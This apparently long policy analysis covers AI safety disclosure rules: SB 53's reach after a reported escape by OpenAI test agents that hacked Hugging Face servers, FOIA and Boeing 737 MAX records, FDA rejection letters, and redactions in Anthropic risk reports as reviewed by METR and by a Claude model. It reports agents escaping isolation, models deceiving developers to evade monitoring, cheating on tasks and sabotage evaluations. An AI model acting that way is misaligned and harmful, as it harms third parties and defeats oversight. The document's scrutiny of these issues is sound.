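The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener considered the law's narrowness a mistake.

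The statute's definitions help to explain the gap, because an alarming break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all of them. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger the duty to report, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

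California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of the maximum penalty under SB 53.

Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026),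 OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He added that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and none appears to have ruled on a redaction under SB 53. The disputed redactions are in answers to an investigator, not in documents that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish. The dispute still matters for the five-year retention rule, which is useful mainly because an investigator might later demand the full text. If Bonta is right, a company can resist such a demand for months.

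### Company evidence in federal hands

People who cannot get evidence from a company might ask a government agency that has a copy. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company.

Until 2019, courts generally decided whether information was "confidential" by asking whether its release would do the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which arose from a newspaper's request for food-stamp sales at individual shops. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It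 did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

This test favours secretive companies because it depends on how the particular company treats the information, not on how its industry does. A developer could therefore claim confidentiality for the kind of test result that its rivals routinely publish.

### The Boeing 737 MAX records

The Boeing 737 MAX is an instructive case of Exemption 4 being applied to safety evidence. To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing gave the plane larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. This made the plane more likely to stall in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, that MCAS could activate only in one extreme manoeuvre. A Boeing employee then found that it also activated at speeds typical of ordinary flights,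 but the company did not correct its statement to the FAA, and pilots' manuals did not mention the software. A single faulty sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane. Boeing changed its software, hardware, manuals and training, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020.

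While that review was under way, the passenger group FlyersRights asked for the records behind it. The FAA found 49,000 pages, and the group narrowed its request to the 9,443 that the agency would rely on to decide whether the plane could return to service. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), the FAA eventually listed 108 documents, withheld 37 entirely and released only five without any redactions. Many of the others contained little beyond cover memos and transmittal letters.

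Six aviation experts swore that they could not form any view on whether the plane was safe without this technical evidence. The FAA had published a description of its safety analysis in lay terms, but that was not enough for them. They also had reason not to rely on the FAA's word, because Boeing had already misled the agency about the same software.

FlyersRights appealed, warning in *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* that public access to health and safety data at every federal agency was at stake. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the D.C. Circuit rejected all four of the group's arguments.

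The main argument for release was that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the head of the FAA had told Congress that transparency was key to restoring public trust and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The FAA accepted that a company loses confidentiality if it hands over documents knowing that the agency will publish them, but denied telling Boeing that it would publish these. Boeing added that release would show competitors its designs, certification methods and testing processes. The judges held that general promises of transparency fell far short of an explicit commitment to release these documents, especially since a standing FAA order forbade staff to release a manufacturer's proprietary data without permission.

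FlyersRights also sought four documents containing the FAA's own comments, which the agency had not "obtained from" Boeing. The FAA replied that the comments would reveal Boeing's technical data and methods, and the judges agreed. They noted that an agency can often release part of its comments without revealing such data, but they let the FAA withhold all 79 pages of two of the documents.

The third argument was that Boeing's methods of showing compliance amounted to secret law, because they determined how the FAA would apply its safety rules. The court answered that Boeing had developed these methods for one aircraft and that they bound nobody else.

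Finally, FlyersRights argued that the FAA should have separated the confidential passages from the rest and released more. An FAA official had sworn that further separation would leave only meaningless fragments, and a Boeing paralegal had sworn that even the tables of contents would give competitors a roadmap to Boeing's methods. The court presumes that agencies release what they reasonably can, and the group had no evidence to the contrary, which would have been hard to find without seeing the documents.

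The experts needed the evidence, but the district judge wrote that its importance to outside scrutiny "has no bearing" on whether the law required its release. The appeal court upheld her decision.

If an AI company gives a federal agency its test results under an assurance of privacy, they would probably be exempt from disclosure, as Boeing's information was. The agency's comments on those results could be exempt as well. Results from tests that the government designed and ran would be harder to withhold under Exemption 4, which covers information the government generates only if it reveals what a company supplied. An agency might instead use the exemption for national security.

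### Who checks that a redaction was necessary?

FlyersRights lost, but the procedure it used was more demanding than anything in SB 53.

| | Redaction under SB 53 | Withholding under Exemption 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The company | A federal agency, which may hear the company's objections |
| Who else reads the full text | Nobody, unless an investigator obtains it | The agency's staff |
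| What the public is told | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the company thinks safe | If someone sues, typically a list of the withheld documents and sworn reasons |
| Who can go to court | The attorney general | Anyone whose request the agency refused |

In the Boeing case, FAA specialists reviewed Boeing's objections and found most of them valid. Where they disagreed, Boeing withdrew the objection and the FAA released the material. So even a fairly deferential reviewer got a company to give up some secrecy it had requested but did not need. SB 53 requires redactions to be "necessary", but it does not assign anyone to read the full text and check that they are. It also does not say whether a company's reasonable belief that a redaction was necessary is enough.

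Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way of verifying compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Under the law, an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Such an employee may well know whether a redacted passage really contains a trade secret. But a company could redact a great deal lawfully, and employees would then have no violation to report.

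An annual audit could fill some of the gap, but SB 53 does not require one. The governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required it. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

SB 53 lets a company redact a passage when that is necessary to protect a real trade secret, even if the passage is also the best evidence that a model is dangerous. The law does not require anyone to weigh the secret against the public's need to know. Its ban on misleading statements might require the company to make the danger clear in some other way, but no court has yet decided how much the company would have to say.

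## What do summaries leave out?

Both SB 53 and the EU's code let companies tell the public about their safety evidence through summaries. When a company redacts a document, readers can see where the original text was removed and often roughly how much is missing. A summary is a new text that the holder of the evidence writes, so readers can't see what was left out. If the company with the cyber test also ran a second test that went badly, and described only the first, its summary would look as complete as one from a company that ran a single test.

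To measure what summaries omit, a researcher needs both the summaries and the evidence behind them. Outsiders rarely have both, but drug regulators do.

### Rejected drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it cannot approve a drug as things stand, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the problems and, where possible, ways to fix them. For many years the FDA generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors relied on the company's press release.

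In 2015, Peter Lurie, an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues published a comparison in the medical journal BMJ of 61 letters the agency had sent between August 2008 and June 2013 with the companies' press releases. They split each letter into separate statements of a problem and looked for each statement in the company's press release (Gaffney 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). A press release counted as a match even if it covered the issue in less detail, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2015).

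| What the FDA told companies | Total | Also in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of any problem | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

In 11 of the 61 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. In those 24 cases, the public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons.

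The 14% figure makes companies look worse than they probably were. Press releases are short and the typical letter contained eight statements, so nobody would expect a company to list every one. Companies also left out other problems, such as manufacturing faults, slightly more often than safety problems, which suggests that they were cutting nearly everything rather than singling out safety. The omissions in the last two rows of the table are harder to excuse. A company can report in one sentence that the regulator wants a new trial, or that more patients died on the drug, and either fact would change what a reasonable reader thinks of the drug. Yet companies left out 13 of the 32 calls for a new trial and six of the seven reports of higher mortality.

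Lurie said that companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). A ban on false statements would therefore have caught very little. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, and a rule like that might have caught more, but only if someone had compared the press release with the letter.

Readers also could not have used a company's candour to guess at the drug's prospects. The figures in Pink Sheet show at least one match for 17 of the 25 drugs that the FDA later approved (68%) and for 20 of the 36 that companies had withdrawn or that were still pending (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

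The study was itself a summary of sealed evidence. Lurie's team did not identify the companies or the drugs, so outsiders could not check the matching. All six researchers also worked for an agency that had considered publishing the letters. But they published their method and counts, and so disclosed more than most of the press releases did.

FDA staff found that companies disclosed even less when the agency refused to begin reviewing an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 such refusals. Companies disclosed only 16 of them, and 35 (5%) of the FDA's 644 reasons for them. This may be because investors often know roughly when to expect a final decision and would notice if a company said nothing, while an early refusal is easier to keep quiet.

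### What happened when the regulator published the letters

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but drug companies objected that they contained confidential information, and the agency did not act. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of them. The FDA said in its announcement that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, and cited Lurie's study. This first release told the public little new. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the letters all concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that most were already on its website.

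The second release, in September 2025, was more useful. The FDA published 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. From then on, a company writing a press release had to assume that readers could soon compare it with the letter. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warned companies that investors could cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit.

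Companies seem to have become more forthcoming. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the rejection letter with its own announcement. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* quotes an analyst, Ritu Baral, who thinks companies now give more detail. She also recalled a company that, when letters were still private, kept insisting it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. She later obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, and found that the FDA's position had been clear throughout. But Baral had seen no formal study of the policy's effect. Someone could now repeat Lurie's comparison on recent letters, and this time outsiders could check it.

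The FDA redacts the rejection letters it publishes, and the meeting minutes remain private. The letters also give only the regulator's side. When the agency published its letter to Capricor Therapeutics, the company accused it of misinterpreting the trial data, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports. The letters may become clearer or more guarded now that their writers expect the public to read them. A consultant told BioSpace that both companies and the FDA would start writing differently.

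The FDA's policy of publishing rejection letters has also been unstable. In April 2026 an unnamed drug maker petitioned the agency to warn companies before publishing a letter and let them object. The company argued that the releases were unlawful, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. It also complained that companies had never disclosed many of the rejections, but that is a good reason to publish them. The FDA stopped releasing letters that month and resumed on July 10 with 14 new ones. By November it appeared to have stopped again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

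Publishing the FDA's rejection letters is difficult for both legal and practical reasons. FDA rules treat even the existence of an unannounced application as confidential, and a former FDA chief of staff says in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal". Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recalls that Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who favoured publication, gave up the idea because redacting the letters would have taken too many staff.

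Europe's drug regulator usually writes its own public account of a refusal. Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues have proposed that the FDA publish a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a complete response letter unreadable (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). A regulator's summary can also omit things, but the regulator isn't trying to sell the drug.

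### Tamiflu

Journal articles are also summaries, even though they are much longer than press releases and other scientists review them before publication. The fullest account of a drug trial is the clinical study report, which the company writes for regulators and which can run to thousands of pages.

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu partly because they hoped it would prevent serious complications. A 2003 article pooled ten of the company's trials and reported that 0.7% of people with confirmed influenza who took the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals, and Roche had not published its largest treatment trial at all. Reviewers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 article, but in 2009 a Japanese paediatrician told them that they could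 not check most of the trials behind it. They asked Roche for the data, and after a long public campaign the company released the full reports in 2013.

The Cochrane reviewers published their new conclusions in 2014, using the full reports of 20 trials:

- **Symptoms.** The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. This benefit survived.
- **Hospital admissions.** The reviewers found no significant reduction among adults.
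- **Pneumonia.** Doctors in the trials recorded about one case fewer per 100 adults treated, but none of the reports gave laboratory or other diagnostic confirmation. In the trials with the most detailed diagnostic forms, the difference was not significant.
- **Harms.** The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 adults treated and vomiting in about one in 22.

Of the two best-known articles on treatment trials, one did not mention serious adverse events and the other stated that none were related to the drug. The full reports for those trials listed ten serious adverse events, including three marked as possibly related to the drug.

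The change on hospital admissions is less clear-cut, because the reviewers also counted different people. The 2003 article included only patients with confirmed influenza. The Cochrane reviewers included everyone in the trials, arguing that the drug might interfere with the antibody test used to confirm infection. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues returned to counting only confirmed cases, using data on individual patients, and again found fewer admissions. The full reports therefore did not settle whether Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital, but they did show outsiders that the answer depended on whom the analysis included, which readers of the 2003 article could not test.

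### A checklist for AI tests

An AI developer chooses which tests to describe in its system card and in how much detail, and nobody outside the company has to review the card. One way to make omissions visible is to agree in advance on what a summary should contain.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

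| Category | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; who or what graded the answers, and how |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The exact model version; which safeguards were active; the techniques used |
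| Performance | Average or best scores; the uncertainty; the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another comparison with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have disproved it; how long staff had to interpret the results; notable disagreements |

Meeting a criterion's minimum earns partial credit, and full credit requires further items. Several criteria, such as the time allowed for interpretation, carry almost no security risk.

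The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues lets developers leave hazardous details out of the public report. The developer should show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish the third party's statement. Readers then know what kind of detail is missing and who has seen it. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test.

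Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three system cards from spring 2025 against the STREAM list, which all three researchers had helped to write. The cards were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the card separately before all three discussed the result, and they invited the companies to object. The cards were published before STREAM, so the scores show what developers reported without such a list, not how well they followed one.

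For their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google 5 of 19. These companies were among the most open, since some others had published nothing detailed enough to score. Each reported some things that the others left out, but together they at least partly met only 16 of the 23 criteria. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or said what concrete results would have overturned its conclusion.

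Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Those scores were already public, so Google can't have left them out because the information was too dangerous to share.

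OpenAI's card for o3 reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, in a version where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The card's equal scores had suggested that o3 was no more capable than o1. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published the card, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that an easy format might hide a difference between the models.

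Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers could not tell whether a good score meant the model could recall facts or could plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the hazardous parts removed, which would leave the other 32 questions usable for future tests.

### Before or after safeguards

STREAM also calls for reporting which safeguards were active during a test, because they can change what a score means. A test without safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who bypasses them or steals the model, while a test with them measures what an ordinary user could get from it, provided the testers try hard enough to get past the safeguards.

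*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from FAR.AI, examines whether companies published results with safeguards, without them, or both for older models. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic published only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, from "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, so readers cannot tell what the results were with or without safeguards.

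The researchers then ran a small experiment to show why both matter. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on a public set of chemistry questions. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A summary that gave only the first score would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so the experiment was an illustration and not a full safety test.

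In the cyber example, a score of six out of 50 is much less reassuring if the safeguards were on. The model might have refused the other 44 tasks, and an attacker who got around the refusals might complete many of those tasks.

### Two summaries of the same test

Suppose the company ran its cyber test with the safeguards off and gave the model ten attempts at each task. It could publish this:

> We take cyber risk extremely seriously. Before release, our experts put the model through an extensive set of demanding simulated attacks, developed over many months with leading specialists. It performed comfortably below the level we would consider dangerous. We therefore concluded that the model is safe to release, and we will continue to monitor this important area closely.

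Or it could publish this:

> With its safeguards off and ten attempts per task, the model broke into six of 50 simulated networks. The previous model broke into one, and professional security testers averaged 24. Before testing, we had set 20 as the danger line. The model had only standard tools, so a skilled attacker might get more from it. One of our five reviewers opposed release.

Each summary is 60 words long, and neither contains a task, a transcript or an attack technique. Even if every statement in the first is true, it does little to lower a reader's estimate of the risk, because the company could have written it after almost any score it was willing to call comfortable, including one from a test with the safeguards on.

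The second lets readers see that professionals scored only slightly above the danger line, which suggests that the company did not set it absurdly high. Readers can also see that the score rose from one to six in a single generation, and ask how soon a model will reach 20. They learn about the limited tools and the reviewer who objected, both of which the company would probably have preferred to leave out. Rivals can use the scores to see how quickly the company's models are improving, which is a commercial disadvantage for the company but not a security risk.

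Even the second summary covers only the test the company chose to describe. The company could reassure readers about the rest by also listing every cyber test it ran before release, with one line on each and a note beside any result it is withholding. If a large developer left a test with a bad result off a list it called complete, it would risk a fine under SB 53's ban on false statements.

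## How can a reader judge a redaction?

Unlike a summary, a redacted document shows readers where something is missing. It usually also includes the publisher's reason for the redaction, and readers can check whether that reason fits the location and size of the gap.

Suppose the company with the cyber test publishes an account with two gaps:

> The model broke into [number redacted: public safety] of 50 simulated networks. It usually got in by [three lines redacted: public safety].

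The second gap is easy to accept because it falls where a reader would expect an attack technique, its three lines are enough to describe one, and publishing the technique could help an attacker. The first gap is suspicious because a score alone would not help anyone break into a network. The company may well have a commercial reason to hide its score, but it gave a different reason.

Readers can also imagine the worst text that would fit a gap. If they know from elsewhere in the account that the model stayed below the danger line of 20, the missing number is at most 19, and they can ask whether they would still accept the company's conclusion at 19. This works only when the surrounding text limits what the gap could contain.

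Readers can often infer less from real redactions. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the redacted appendix comes between one on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), so it probably concerns security too. But readers can't tell how long it was. The next appendix starts on the same page as the redaction notice, which could have replaced one paragraph or thirty pages. Black bars over the original text would have shown its length.

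### Anthropic's rules

SB 53 makes companies justify redactions in the documents it covers. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports are in sections 3.5 and 3.6 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

Section 3.5 commits Anthropic to aim for as few redactions as possible, but the permitted reasons are broad. For instance, Anthropic may remove text to meet contractual obligations to third parties, which a company can create for itself by signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists but only aims to give a brief reason, which it warns will in many cases be "very high-level".

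Anthropic has sometimes described a stricter test for commercial secrets. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed commercially sensitive text only where no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it, and it used almost the same words in a later risk report. This test at least weighs the secret against the public's interest, which SB 53 does not require, although the company does the weighing.

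Employees provide a further check, because Anthropic expects them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of those staff were supposed to receive the full report. Anthropic said it made the change because some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. It thus acknowledges that its redactions can hide material information.

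Section 3.6 makes a full outside review compulsory only when a report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model.** This means that Anthropic has concluded that the model crosses its threshold for automating AI research. Roughly, either its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is advancing at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.
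- **It is "significantly redacted".** This means that the redactions omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this judgement.

A report could therefore be mostly black bars without triggering a compulsory review, as long as Anthropic thought its models were below the threshold.

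The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can close this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of any risk report or part of one, regardless of the models' capabilities, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. But the review may be private, in which case the public would learn nothing from it.

In a full review, Anthropic may withhold text from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and to assess its redactions on four criteria:

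| Criterion | What the reviewer should assess |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of text the company removed, and how much |
| Justification | Whether the publicly stated reasons are right |
| Balance | Whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report |

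The last criterion is too narrow because it covers only disagreement. A reviewer might agree with the company only because of something in a redacted passage, and readers would want to know that the agreement depended on text they cannot see.

### Five redactions

METR applied these criteria in March 2026 to a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic (2026) dates the public version to February 10. METR received the unredacted text the next day and sent Anthropic its updated review on March 4, so the first readers had no outside opinion on the redactions for at least three weeks.

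METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redacted passages, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR accepted these labels, although it noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It disputed the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", and preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

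The dispute over the label matters because readers use labels to guess what was redacted. "Public safety" suggests information that could help a criminal hurt people, while "operational security" suggests details of how the company protects itself, which a reader might weigh differently.

On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, except for some information in one passage that Anthropic could have released with little harm. Redactions often remove too much, because it is easier to cut a whole paragraph than to find the few sensitive sentences in it. METR did not say which passage it meant, so readers cannot make a specific request for the information.

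The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but had two major objections to the evidence, both about arguments Anthropic had made publicly. One was that Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey to show that the model could not work like an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's report said that none of the 16 participants thought it could be made to do so within three months. According to the separate system card, five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. Anyone could have found this by comparing the two public documents, so it is useful to examine the published text as well as the redactions.

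### The 2025 pilot

METR first used the four criteria on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made relatively small redactions, which covered how it trained its models and filtered their training data, how the models differed across generations, and the status of its internal research. METR agreed with Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

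METR publicly confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. This gives readers some assurance that the company did not quietly alter other parts of the text. Only someone with both the redacted and unredacted versions can confirm this, and it is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can tell readers about a redacted document.

Some of the pilot redactions removed important information. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, relying partly on an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training it. The estimate was important to METR's view of what Opus 4 could do. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the figure secret, but recommended that the public report summarise what was missing. The final version told readers that Anthropic had given METR such an estimate and some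 details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

A redaction can therefore be reasonable and still withhold information that matters to a report's conclusions. Readers of the pilot report did not know the figure, but they knew what kind of figure it was, which claim depended on it and who had seen it. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered four companies, opened with a statement on whether redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

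### Evidence that was never in the report

The March 2026 review also shows the limits of studying redactions. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and the private answers changed its judgement on several points:

- METR had marked as significant its concern that too little was known about whether the training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic told it more about how the company had scanned the tasks, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. It also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although people at the company had done a basic check of those.
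- METR dropped an objection about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research after Anthropic told it something about the cause.
- It dropped another after Anthropic said that the model generally did reason in writing about its decisions to cheat on a set of impossible tasks.
- Anthropic disclosed problems with a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model probably did worse than the published score. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.
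- Information about how training had changed since the previous model made METR less willing to take comfort from that model's good behaviour.

The changes went in both directions, so private correspondence did more than give the company a chance to persuade its reviewer. But the original report contained none of this information, so Anthropic had nothing to redact. A reader could have studied all five marked gaps without suspecting that a scan had failed on 4% of the tasks.

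METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to include or exclude each piece of this information. The four criteria apply to redactions, so they did not require this review. Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to cover any considerations material to the company's analysis, so an important omission could break the policy. But readers cannot see such an omission, and SB 53 has the same gap.

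METR partly made up for this by labelling objections "resolved by private correspondence" when private answers had led it to drop them, and by saying where a private answer had made an issue less severe. Readers could therefore see which of METR's judgements depended on information they had not been given. In at least one case, Anthropic then made the information public in a revised report, and METR removed the issue.

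Under their confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could also remove sensitive information from METR's own review and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, veto its publication. It did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed, told readers it had done so, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

### Asking a model to look for omissions

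A reviewer has to look beyond a report to find what it leaves out. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave this job to one of its own models. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 had access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the review appears under misalignment, one of several risks the report covers.

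Claude took 24 minutes. It first stated its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. It objected to the complete redaction of the incident it considered especially informative about the models' alignment. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the published risk level from very low to low.

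Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It did not replace the redacted incident with the abstracted version Claude had suggested.

The conflict of interest affects the praise much more than the criticism. A model that was hiding something, or that had learned to please its maker, might well call a reassuring report candid, so readers learn little from its approval. Such a model would have less reason to say that the report was too reassuring or that the company had buried an important incident. Still, Anthropic chose the model, set the question and decided to publish the answer. Readers also cannot tell what a reviewer with more than 24 minutes, or with less in common with its subject, would have found.

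In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed and said Anthropic's report had modestly improved his view of the company. He made this conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Claude's objection worried him because the redacted incident might be worse than the failures Anthropic had described, which the company had called only a representative sample. He wanted the Trust to request an outside review, for the next report at the latest. The Next Web observed that the Trust had not used its power to request one.

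Mowshowitz pointed to a part of the report listed in the contents as "Automated offline monitoring evaluations". If the missing incident belongs there, it may concern how well the company detects misbehaviour by its models. A reader can't infer much more from its position. Readers also learn from Claude's comment that a reviewer who had seen the incident thought it important.

Outside reviews followed, though the Trust is not known to have requested them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, more than nine weeks after the report came out. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report, so unlike Claude, they could not search the company's records for omissions. Anthropic again had the right to redact or veto the review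 but made no redactions.

### When most of the evidence is redacted

On November 5, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time the redactions were large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

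That reason is hard to classify. Helping rivals would hurt Anthropic commercially, but the company also considers very fast AI progress dangerous, so it could present the same redaction as a safety measure. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered, so even an honest label may be vague.

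| Document | What Anthropic removed | Stated reason | Importance to METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot risk report | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Misuse; commercial sensitivity | Estimates and details comparing the models were material |
| Claude Opus 4.6 risk report | Five passages | Intellectual property (four); public safety (one) | Little influence |
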